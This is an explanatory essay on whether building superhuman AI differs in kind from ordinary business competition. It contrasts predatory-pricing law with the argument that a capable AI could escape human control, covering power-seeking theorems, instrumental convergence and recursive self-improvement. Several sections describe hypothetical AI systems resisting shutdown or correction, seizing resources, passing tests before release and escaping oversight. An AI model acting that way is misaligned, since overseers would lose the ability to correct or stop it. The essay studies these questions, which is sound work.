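# Is building superhuman AI a different kind of risk from ordinary business competition?

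## Ordinary competitive harm, superhuman AI and what a difference in kind means

The companies that build the most capable AI systems compete as other businesses do, on price and quality and for staff and investors. Many AI researchers, and some heads of these companies, think the industry's attempt to build AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything poses a different kind of risk from ordinary business. They argue that such a system could permanently end human control over the future, and that no lawsuit or fine could restore that control. Critics answer that great capability alone does not lead to this outcome, and that the law of negligence, product safety and market power already gives governments the tools they need. If the critics are right, AI companies can stay under the same rules as other firms, perhaps with stricter enforcement. But if AI could end human control for good,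 suing after the harm had happened would be too late.

In this comparison, ordinary competitive conduct means whatever firms do to win business, including unlawful acts such as collusion and predatory pricing. Predatory pricing is a good example because one firm sets out to destroy another, and courts have a fairly exact test for when that is illegal.

### What courts count as harm

Most of the damage that firms do to each other is legal. A bakery that opens across the street from an older one and sells better bread may put it out of business, and the older bakery's owner has no legal claim. The main US competition statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, outlaws monopolization and conspiracies in restraint of trade. But the Supreme Court long ago read it to forbid only *unreasonable* restraints, according to a guide to the antitrust laws by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition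 law.

A firm engages in predatory pricing when it sells below cost to drive out rivals, with a realistic prospect of recovering the loss through higher prices later. The US test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (1993). Liggett, a cigarette maker whose market share had shrunk to about 2%, had brought out cheap generic cigarettes in 1980. Brown & Williamson entered the same segment in 1984 and undercut it with rebates to wholesalers. Liggett sued. The Court held that a plaintiff in such a case must prove two things:

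1. The rival's prices were below an appropriate measure of its own costs.
2. The rival had a reasonable prospect of recouping what it lost by selling so cheaply. Under the Sherman Act's rule on monopolization the wording is stricter, and the plaintiff must show a "dangerous probability" of recoupment.

In an invented example of how the two parts work, a firm makes a product for $10 a unit, which is roughly the competitive price. It sells a million units at $7 and loses $3 million. Its only rival cannot keep up and closes. The firm then raises the price to $13, sells another million units, and takes in $3 million more than it would have earned at the competitive price. That is not quite enough to meet the test, because the Court also counts the time value of money. At 5% interest for one year, the firm needs $3.15 million, or another 50,000 units sold at $13. Once it has a good prospect of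 selling those too, both parts of the test are met. The rival sues and proves that the price war cost it $2 million. US law triples proven antitrust damages, so the court awards $6 million, and the firm, which had roughly broken even on the scheme, ends up about $6 million behind.

The outcome changes if new competitors can enter the market easily and do so as soon as the price rises above $10. The predator then never gets to charge $13. It has lost $3 million, its customers have gained $3 million from lower prices, and the rival has still lost $2 million and perhaps its whole business. The rival now collects nothing, because the antitrust laws exist, in a phrase the Court repeated, for "the protection of competition, not competitors". Even an act of pure malice by one firm against another does not on its own violate them.

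A jury awarded Liggett $49.6 million, which the trial court trebled to $148.8 million before ruling that Brown & Williamson was entitled to win anyway. The Supreme Court upheld that ruling, though it accepted that a reasonable jury could find that Brown & Williamson had meant to harm competition and had sold below cost for 18 months. Brown & Williamson held only 11 to 12% of the cigarette market, so for it to recover each dollar it lost in the price war, the industry would have had to earn about nine dollars in excess profit, eight of which would have gone to its competitors. The Court saw no realistic prospect of the industry earning that much.

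The legal test for predatory pricing is hard to pass, and people dispute whether it is too hard. The FTC says real cases are rare, since the strategy is profitable only if much higher prices later make up for the losses. *Predatory pricing strategic theory and legal policy*, a critique of the case law, describes the basis for the courts' belief that such cases are rare as uncertain and at odds with modern economic analysis. If the critique is right, some companies that engage in predatory pricing escape liability. A gap in the law does not prove that AI is a special case, because competition law also has gaps for ordinary products such as cigarettes.

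### What the remedies depend on

The $6 million judgment in the worked example is effective only under four conditions that a court would take for granted. First, the victim survives in the sense that the rival's owners or creditors can still bring a claim after its factory has shut. Second, money can make up for the loss, because what the rival lost was money. Third, the conduct can be stopped, since the firm can obey a judge's order to end the scheme by changing its prices. Fourth, the court is stronger than the offender. If the managers refuse to pay, officials can seize the firm's bank accounts, and the managers can't prevent it.

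These conditions are not fully met even in everyday cases. Vincent Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists what a person with a privacy claim against a digital company has to do: identify the responsible legal entity, prove what it did and perhaps what it intended, find a court that accepts the case, and get that court to enforce its decision. Many claimants fail at one of these steps. But a legislature can make the process shorter by passing a better statute, and the claimant will still be alive to use it.

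In *Brooke Group*, the Supreme Court admitted that the exclusionary effect of some price cuts is "beyond the practical ability of a judicial tribunal to control" without frightening firms out of honest discounts. Nobody doubted that Brown & Williamson would obey an order from the Court. The limit was on what judges can know, since a predatory price cut and a competitive one look much the same to them.

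A lawsuit for damages also comes only after the harm is done. Müller observes that societies have usually made a serious effort to steer technologies such as cars, plastics and nuclear power only after they had caused some harm. Learning from the first accidents is a reasonable way to regulate cars, because they leave nearly everyone alive and able to write better rules.

### Superintelligence and existential risk

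A superintelligence is an AI system, or group of systems, that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes Good and a definition similar to the one above, from a petition by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of such systems. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that there is no agreed technical threshold, so people may well disagree about whether a given system qualifies.

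The definition concerns capability, meaning how well a system performs tasks, regardless of what it is disposed or permitted to do. A system that meets the definition may or may not have power, which is the ability to change the world as one chooses even when others resist. Capability is only one source of power, along with money, legal authority, weapons and the loyalty of other people. So even if a system outperforms us, a further argument is needed to show that it will rule us.

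An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but can never regain any real say over what happens to them. A war that killed a hundred million people would be horrific, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. The route from AI to existential catastrophe that worries researchers most is loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system that acts against their wishes. Losing control of one minor system might do only local damage, but the loss becomes existential when it is permanent and extends to the things humanity cannot do without.

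As of early December 2026 nobody has built a superintelligence, though current systems do some things that no human had managed. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's model for the hardest projects. According to the safety documentation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, and it is the company's first released model to reach "High" for AI self-improvement. The same week Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, which he had found with an internal version of the company's Claude model. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical reasoning, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of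 the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Alpöge chose the direction of the work but says that Claude often "outpaced" him, and another mathematician remarked that no human yet fully understands the result, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, however, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles messy real tasks far less well than benchmark scores suggest. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, believes the remaining obstacles to AI surpassing people in every field are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", as quoted in Raj's *Superintelligence is arriving* (2026). The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told CBS News in September, before the Riemann proof, that current systems were nowhere near the general capabilities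 of humans.

### Four things "categorically different" can mean

People who call superintelligence categorically different from ordinary business risk may be making any of four claims, and they often make several at once.

1. Size: the harm is larger.
2. Repair: nobody can undo the harm or make it good afterwards.
3. Agency: the harm comes from an agent with aims of its own, and not just from people using a tool.
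4. Rules: the harm calls for other rules or remedies, and more of the existing ones will not do.

For a legislature, only the rules claim amounts to a difference in kind. The other three claims are possible reasons to accept it, but one can be true without the others. In particular, size can grow enormously while nothing else changes.

The Institute for Local Self-Reliance (ILSR), a group that campaigns against corporate concentration, asserts in *Competition Snuffed Out* that Amazon lost $3 billion selling books below cost over its first six years. That is a thousand times the loss in the worked example. Suppose the allegation is true and Amazon had a good prospect of recouping the money. The booksellers it hurt, or their creditors, could still sue. Money would still compensate them for lost profits, and if some towns lost a good bookshop, someone could open another. People at Amazon set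 the prices, for commercial reasons that any judge would recognise. The two-part test would apply in the same way. ILSR does want Congress to change the law, but it objects to how courts read the antitrust statutes, and that objection would apply to the $3 million case as well.

Each of the other claims can also be true without the rest. A death caused by a fall from a faulty ladder is irreparable, but it is small on the scale of a society, and product liability law deals with such deaths routinely. A guard dog has aims of its own, in a modest way, but when it bites a postman, the owner pays the medical bill. Governments set a water company's prices in advance, unlike a bakery's, because the water company has no competitors. That difference in rules has nothing to do with catastrophe or with machines that have aims of their own.

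A defender of the rules claim could argue for it from the other three claims. Size alone supports it only when the harm is large enough to break one of the conditions on which remedies depend. Suppose a firm with $5 billion in assets sells a product that could do $500 billion of damage. The firm can pay for only one per cent of that, so the threat of a lawsuit loses most of its force, and trebling the damages adds no deterrence. Human extinction is the extreme case, because no plaintiff or court would remain. At that point the argument depends on whether the harm can be repaired, and no longer on the number of dollars or lives lost. Agency also matters, because an order to stop works on managers through their fear of fines and prison, and an AI system that had escaped its developer's control might have no such fear.

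Irreparable harm from AI could also come from the people who control it, even if the machine had no aims of its own. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a public statement carried by CBS News in September 2026 that if companies did succeed in controlling superintelligent systems, they would have created "the most intense concentration of power in human history", in the hands of very few people. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, denies that superintelligence is coming and sees the danger in the people who own the technology. The two disagree sharply about the forecast, but in these warnings both are concerned with harm caused by people.

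The rules claim is also ambiguous, because it doesn't make clear which rules superhuman AI's would differ from. OpenAI, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time), makes a version of the claim in *People must remain in control of the future*. It welcomes commercial competition in AI, but for superintelligence it proposes limits on how far systems may exceed human intelligence, and it would let developers pass each capability threshold only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this proposal, since shared standards would also bind its rivals, and it complains that pausing work on its own models in September put it at a competitive disadvantage. Even so, the proposal departs from the logic of *Brooke Group*, where a plaintiff has to prove a loss after it happens, by placing the burden of proof on the developer before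 anyone is hurt.

That is a real difference from competition law, but much less of a difference from law as a whole, because governments already make companies prove that a medicine is safe before they sell it and license nuclear power stations before they start operating. A critic can therefore accept that lawsuits after the fact are the wrong tool for superintelligence and still deny that it needs a new kind of legal tool. Müller warns that people who work in ethics and policy tend to overestimate the threat from a new technology and underestimate how far existing regulation reaches, and he gives product liability as his example. To answer him, someone who thinks superintelligence does need a new kind of legal tool has to show that the rules written for reactors and drugs would fail too, for instance because a system could pass every test before release and escape correction afterwards.

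## The argument that a more capable agent could escape human control

A regulator can close a nuclear power station or recall a medicine that turns out to be dangerous. People who want rules of another kind for superintelligence argue that nobody could do the same to a sufficiently capable AI system. Most versions of the argument rely on five premises:

1. Somebody builds an AI system that surpasses humans in every strategically useful skill.
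2. The system pursues objectives, meaning that it picks actions for their results and tries another route when one fails.
3. Those objectives are not reliably the ones that its developers or society intended.
4. Where its objectives conflict with ours, control of the future goes to the most capable agent.
5. No outside authority can then correct the error.

If all five premises are true, humans lose control for good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the argument widely known, had particular skills in mind for the first premise. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) lists them as strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, economic productivity and the ability to increase one's own intelligence.

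Greater capability supplies only the first premise. A system could answer any question better than a human expert and then stop, so the claim that it pursues objectives needs separate support. Aguirre (2025), a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He thinks that extremely capable tools without that combination could stay under human control. But companies have a reason to build systems that pursue objectives, because customers will pay more for one that finishes a week's work alone than for one that needs instructions every ten minutes. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*.

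The premise about control assumes that a more capable system would have more power, and many critics doubt that intelligence brings power so directly. Even if the premise is true, it follows that nobody could correct the error only if people fail to notice the fault while the system is still weak enough to stop, and also have no other AI systems of similar strength to help them.

A chain of five premises also leaves a lot of room for disagreement. Someone who thinks each premise is 90% likely, given the ones before it, should put the conclusion at 59%, while someone who thinks each is 50% likely should put it at 3%. Both may have reasoned correctly and would still want very different laws.

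### From Good's machine to Russell's gorillas

I. J. Good's 1965 account of an "ultraintelligent machine" was mainly about how the first premise might come true. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed us at all such activities could design better machines than we can. An intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow, he wrote in a passage quoted in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). Good also called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. So even the first well-known version of the argument treated control as a separate condition that intelligence alone would not satisfy.

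Bostrom added the idea that people, governments and machines compete, and that one of them may gain what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough for "complete world domination". He thinks a machine would most likely get one through an intelligence explosion.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrates the argument with gorillas in *Human Compatible* (2019). Gorillas and humans descend from a common ancestor. A gorilla is much stronger than a person, yet whether gorillas survive now depends almost entirely on human decisions about forests and poaching, which gorillas cannot influence. Russell asks whether people who build machines more intelligent than themselves would end up in the same position.

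*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, by the research group AI Impacts, sets out a general form of this comparison as the "second species" argument. According to this argument, humans dominate other animals mainly because of superior cognitive and coordination abilities, so a new "species" with abilities superior to ours would dominate us in the same way, and AI will in effect be such a species. AI Impacts notes that human dominance may owe less to individual brains than to culture, which lets people store what they learn and pass it on. That objection may not help humans much, because AI systems can copy information to each other far faster than people can teach. Another objection is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't seem to have dominated them.

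A more important difference is that AI developers design their systems, whereas gorillas did not design humans. Developers choose what a system is rewarded for, test it before release and control the resources it needs to run. This advantage only helps if they can use it to get the system's objectives right, so the argument still needs its premise about objectives and can't rely on the gorilla comparison instead. I think Russell would agree, because he proposes building machines that stay uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to accept correction.

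Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run a research institute that has worked on the problem for two decades, are much less hopeful. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow modern AI systems more than they build them. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, but nobody writes its aims into it or can read them off afterwards. They compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners that contain no energy. They think training will similarly produce objectives that fit the developers' wishes during training but diverge from them later, when the system has more options. AI Impacts offers an objection to this kind of reasoning, which is that people have long made good use of biological products whose workings they did not understand.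 Yeast would be an example, though it cannot plan better than the people who use it, as a superhuman AI could.

The page *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?* on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book connects the argument to business through an imagined case. Nuclear plants become more profitable the more highly their owners enrich the uranium, until at some unknown level of enrichment a plant ignites the atmosphere and kills everyone. Half a dozen companies are enriching as fast as they can. If AI is like this, companies get no warning from ordinary competition, since each step towards the threshold earns more money than the one before. The comparison assumes that a threshold exists, which is what the five premises are supposed to establish.

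### Intelligence and goals can vary independently

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom presents the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake). This is his answer to many people's first objection to the argument, that a truly intelligent system would know better than to do something terrible.

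A chess program, for example, searches through possible moves and picks the one with the best score. If a programmer reverses the scores, the same search is just as good at finding the fastest way to lose, because nothing in the search itself favours winning.

Some philosophers reject the thesis because they think that there are moral truths and that any sufficiently rational agent would discover and act on them. But even if such truths exist, an agent might understand them and not care, just as many intelligent people do things they know are wrong.

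The thesis is weaker than it sounds, because it concerns only what is possible. If intelligence is compatible with any goal, it is compatible with kindness too. The thesis implies that greater capability won't automatically bring good objectives, but it gives no reason to expect bad ones. Whether a system's objectives are good depends on alignment, the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or society intend. Developers train current models on human writing and human feedback, so they don't pick goals at random. How well this training works is an empirical question, and tests of current models have produced both reassuring and worrying results.

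### Why different goals might lead to the same means

An AI system with harmless-sounding objectives might still be dangerous if the best way to achieve them uses things that people need. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. A system built to maximise a shipping firm's profits and one built to cure malaria would both get further with more computing power and money, and neither could finish if somebody switched it off. According to Benthall, Bostrom's list of such means also includes better technology, greater intelligence and keeping one's present goals.

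None of this requires the system to be hostile to humans. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) reports that almost all serious writers on the subject worry about machines being indifferent to us, and reject the film plot in which machines come to hate us. Eden, whose report drew on almost a decade of work on the debate, took this worry seriously but concluded that the risk of AI is essentially like that of any powerful technology.

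A means can be useful for a goal and still not be worth pursuing. More money would help the malaria system, but stealing it might lead the developer to shut the system down, and then it would cure nobody. So whether a capable system would seize resources depends on how useful they are and how likely it is to succeed. Its chances of success rise with capability, so a system that behaved well because it could not get away with anything else might behave differently as it became more capable.

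Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized part of this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent always acts optimally for that function. They define a state's power as, roughly, the average value an optimal agent could obtain from that state onwards, taken over many possible reward functions. A state with high power therefore tends to be useful whatever the agent's goal is.

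In an invented example, an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four final states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the agent does best by staying on. If staying on led to 999 final states instead of three, shutdown would be the best choice in only one case in a thousand.

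Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose one action leaves open a copy of every option that another action does, and more besides. Of all the ways to rearrange any reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many favour the first action as favour the second. So in environments with the right symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown.

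The theorem holds even if the agent has nothing like a survival instinct. But it counts possible reward functions, which doesn't establish how likely training is to produce one of them. Most ways of assembling aircraft parts produce something that can't fly, but engineers still build aircraft because they don't choose the arrangement at random. The theorem also treats everyone else as part of a fixed environment, so "power" here means having many useful options, not the ability to prevail over people who resist. The paper cautions that learned behaviour is rarely optimal and that its results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli resolved the limitation about optimality by showing that similar results hold for many decision procedures that are not optimal.

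In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the leading theorems of this kind all fall short of what the existential argument needs. The argument needs the claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, which is much stronger than the claim that they would find some power useful. Thorstad denies that the theorems establish the stronger claim.

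In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow examines Bostrom's idea by supposing that an agent's desires are random and using decision theory to work out which choices it would lean towards. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, or allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. The biases can also conflict. An attempt to take control from humans would open up many options if it worked, but it would leave a great deal to chance.

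A conditional claim survives these criticisms. If a very capable system has objectives that its developers did not intend, it will often have some reason to resist correction or shutdown. The theorem does not show that the system will have unintended objectives or that its resistance would succeed.

### How self-improvement could run away

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human work. The five premises don't require it, since ordinary research could produce a superintelligence slowly. But a fast feedback loop would make the later premises easier to believe, because one system could get far ahead of the others and people would have little time to find and correct a fault.

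A simple model describes the possibilities:

dC/dt = kC^r

Here C is capability, t is time and k is a constant for everything else that affects the pace of research. The exponent r measures how strongly present capability speeds up further progress, after allowing for discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out. Each doubling of capability takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes four months.

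| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes, compared with the last | 1.41 times as long | the same time | 0.71 times as long |
| First doubling | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Third doubling | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| Fifth doubling | 16 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| Total for five doublings | 45 months | 20 months | 11 months |

At r = 0.5, AI still helps to build better AI, but progress slows down. At r = 1, growth is exponential. At r = 1.5, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to 4/(1 − 0.707), or about 14 months, so in theory capability becomes infinite within that time. When Good writes "unquestionably", he is in effect assuming that r is above 1, and nothing in the definition of an ultraintelligent machine guarantees that.

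No real quantity becomes infinite. By the twentieth doubling at r = 1.5, an AI company would have about four hours to design, train and test a system twice as capable as the last one. Training runs take much longer than that, and new chip factories take years. The exponent would also fall along the way. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the example of software already running at 50% of its maximum efficiency, which no amount of intelligence can improve by more than a factor of two. Similarly, if two necessary processes each account for half of a computing bill and AI can improve only one of them, even reducing that process's cost to zero cuts the total bill only by half. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, call the likely result a growth spurt.

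Limits like these rule out infinite progress, but we can't tell from them where it would stop. A spurt that ended well above human level would be enough for the first premise.

Benthall objects that a system may become harder to improve as it becomes more intelligent. Bostrom had proposed that intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", which is how hard the system is to improve. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential, as at r = 1 in the table. Benthall lets recalcitrance rise in proportion to intelligence too. If each extra unit of intelligence adds two units of effort and one unit of recalcitrance, the growth rate levels off at about two units a year, so the system keeps improving at a steady pace.

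He then gives a reason to expect difficulty to rise. Much of intelligence is prediction, and a system can improve its predictions in only four ways. It can calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are perfect. It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It can start from better assumptions, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without evidence. Or it can get better data, which requires interacting with the outside world. Rewriting its own code therefore can't take a system very far.

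This is a good objection to the idea that a program in a sealed box could become omnipotent just by thinking. It is weaker against what AI companies do now, because they give their systems new hardware and data and the means to run experiments. Benthall notes that the cost of getting hardware and data depends on the environment, and he doesn't claim to have settled the matter.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough

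Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI progress would keep speeding up even if the supply of researchers and computing power stayed fixed, which corresponds to r above 1 in the simple model. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On this index, Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a 1% improvement in the efficiency of AI algorithms raises the index by about 0.065 points, and that a 1% increase in research effort eventually improves efficiency by about 1%. One extra point therefore has to raise research productivity by about 15% to lead to another whole point. Staff at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, after a rise of 16 points since early 2025. That is a compound gain of 9% per point, well below the 15% needed,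 which would have made them nine times as productive over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues add that the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

The calculation is rough, as they say, and the 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was growing. An average can stay under the threshold for some time after the latest models have passed it. In July, METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI, published a research note giving the view of two of the paper's authors. They had looked at several possible bottlenecks and did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

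The paper also distinguishes narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI may improve very quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, and much more slowly at messier ones. This distinction is important to the control argument because the first premise requires superiority in *every* strategically useful skill. A feedback loop confined to checkable tasks might produce an AI that is superb at hacking but mediocre at politics.

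Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much AI already contributes to building AI. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a standard test, the company asks each new model to make a small AI training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading these results as a speed-up in real training.

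Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Anthropic picked 129 moments when its researchers had chosen badly and asked various models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the best model's suggestion better than the human's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But picking moments when the humans had chosen badly made them easier to beat. On 127 moments when the humans had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

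By August, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" work when it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Mint reports that Claude did not work with full autonomy in any area Anthropic measured. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

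In November, after examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, the outside evaluator METR concluded that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. TRT Haber's Turkish news report *Yapay zeka modelleri kendi kendini daha hızlı eğitmeye başladı* says the comparison is with March 2024 to October 2025 and covers only well-defined tasks. METR also found that AI was not yet making a large autonomous contribution to the critical stages of training new models. Informal staff surveys suggested productivity gains of up to twelvefold, but METR warned that these were not firm evidence.

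Salvaggio is sceptical of the whole assessment. Anthropic commissioned it, redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, and was about to list its shares on the stock market. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, so it should carry less weight than the measured speed-up.

Even if AI did double the speed of research, that would not show whether the process sustains itself, because AI assistance could raise the pace once and then leave it at the new level. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which rapid progress can happen without self-amplification, and self-amplification can begin before progress visibly accelerates.

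The practical worry is whether people can check each system before it helps build the next. According to Mint, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a human. Anthropic thinks sufficiently aligned models might find solutions to alignment that people have missed. It also describes a future in which the rare faults of today's models compound as those models build their successors, until people lose control of the systems.

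## The objection that greater capability does not by itself bring power

AI research done by AI could give companies far more capable systems. Many critics accept this but see no reason to expect those systems to take control, because the smartest people are often not in charge.

### Clever agents that rule nobody

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, lists gaps she sees in the argument for existential risk. One is that greater intelligence does not necessarily bring power. She points out that elephants do not rule gnats, and that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is a comfortable advantage but not domination. She adds that elected politicians are only slightly more intelligent than average, and that Mensa, a society for people with very high IQ scores, is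 not a major force in the world.

Intelligence helps people gain power, but so do money, social standing, allies and a reputation for being trustworthy, and an AI system might start with none of these. Grace separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that whoever has more control now will tend to have an even larger share later. The second is that whoever is more intelligent will end up with the larger share, even against a rival who starts with more of everything else. The argument about AI depends on the second claim, since humans currently hold the money, the armies and the off switches, but Grace knows of no theoretical reason to believe it.

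The usual reply is that all humans have nearly the same brain, so the similar fortunes of two people with IQs of 100 and 130 are weak evidence of how an agent far more capable than both would fare.

Grace responds with an example from chess. A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score about ten times as much in their games, and every further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. She puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points, or a ratio of 100,000 to 1. The gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points, though she takes those figures from guesses on an online forum. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s and world champion level in 1997, taking about four decades to cross the human range. Grace thinks that if differences this large in human ability don't decide who governs, we should doubt that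 larger ones must.

Her answer shows that the human range can be wide, at least in one game with fixed rules, but it isn't evidence of what happens above that range, where nobody has any experience. Comparisons of individuals also miss an indirect link between intelligence and power. The blogger oliviahelens observes in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that powerful people don't need to be brilliant because they can hire physicists, and that an AI system could hire people and other AI systems too. It would need money to do that, so Grace's point about other resources still applies.

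Grace thinks the amount of intelligence matters. If all AI systems together were slightly more capable than the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann, they probably couldn't take over the world, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million present-day civilizations. So her objection shows that AI systems smarter than any person would not necessarily control everyone, but it doesn't establish how much more capability would be enough.

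### What a superhuman agent could do alone

Grace thinks people confuse a person with a society when they picture, as they often do, an AI somewhat smarter than a human inventing weapons somewhat better than human ones. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with a genius like von Neumann working on it. A genius born in the Stone Age, without such a society to draw on, might have spent all day getting a pot of water.

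Running many copies of an AI system could change this, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose the project took 300,000 years of human work. One AI system that did the work of a hundred people would need 3,000 years to repeat it. A million copies of a system that merely matched one worker would need less than four months, if all the work were thinking and the copies could divide it perfectly. But much of the actual work was building huge plants to produce uranium and plutonium, which thinking cannot replace. Still, the example suggests that the number of copies may matter more than how clever each one is, and AI companies already run tens of thousands of agents at once.

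A society of AI copies would still need to take part in the human economy. People get most of their power by selling their work and buying what others make. AI systems generally don't receive wages, so the proceeds of their work go to their owners. Grace takes this as a reason to expect AI systems to accumulate power slowly, if at all, though it is less reassuring to people who worry about what the owners would do with the money.

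Grace also objects to comparing future AI with unaided humans. An AI agent that makes art would be far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps only slightly faster than an artist in late 2022 who had an image generator. If people keep getting tools with the same abilities as the agents, the gap between people and agents may stay small. Agents would still have some advantages. There might be no equivalent tool, an agent can fit every step of a task to the final goal, and using one's own abilities is smoother than operating a separate program. Grace thinks this smoothness matters most in quick, minor tasks, since someone making one big financial decision has time to use a calculator.

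A lack of trust could also slow AI systems down. If employers don't know a system's goals, they have a reason to give sensitive work to a person with tools, even if the work takes longer. This protection lasts only as long as employers accept the delay, and competition makes that harder.

Finally, some tasks leave little room above human level. No machine can beat a competent human at tic-tac-toe, forks can hardly be improved, and chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. Grace guesses that there is a lot of room for improvement in the areas that matter, but says this isn't obvious. She also names contests as an exception, because a player can always gain by being better than the opponent. A struggle for control is a contest, so a limit on how good medicine can get would not protect the losing side.

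Despite these objections, Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a more complete alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to change society the same way, with people adopting it gradually and staying in charge of it.

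In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor split intelligence into capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and they think humans owe theirs mostly to technology. In a July 2026 conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that we would seem superintelligent to a visitor from the ancient past because we have more knowledge and better tools, although our biology is no better. He argued that AI is another such tool, so better AI makes people more capable too. He describes a race between people who use AI and AI systems acting alone, and he thinks we can make sure that people win it.

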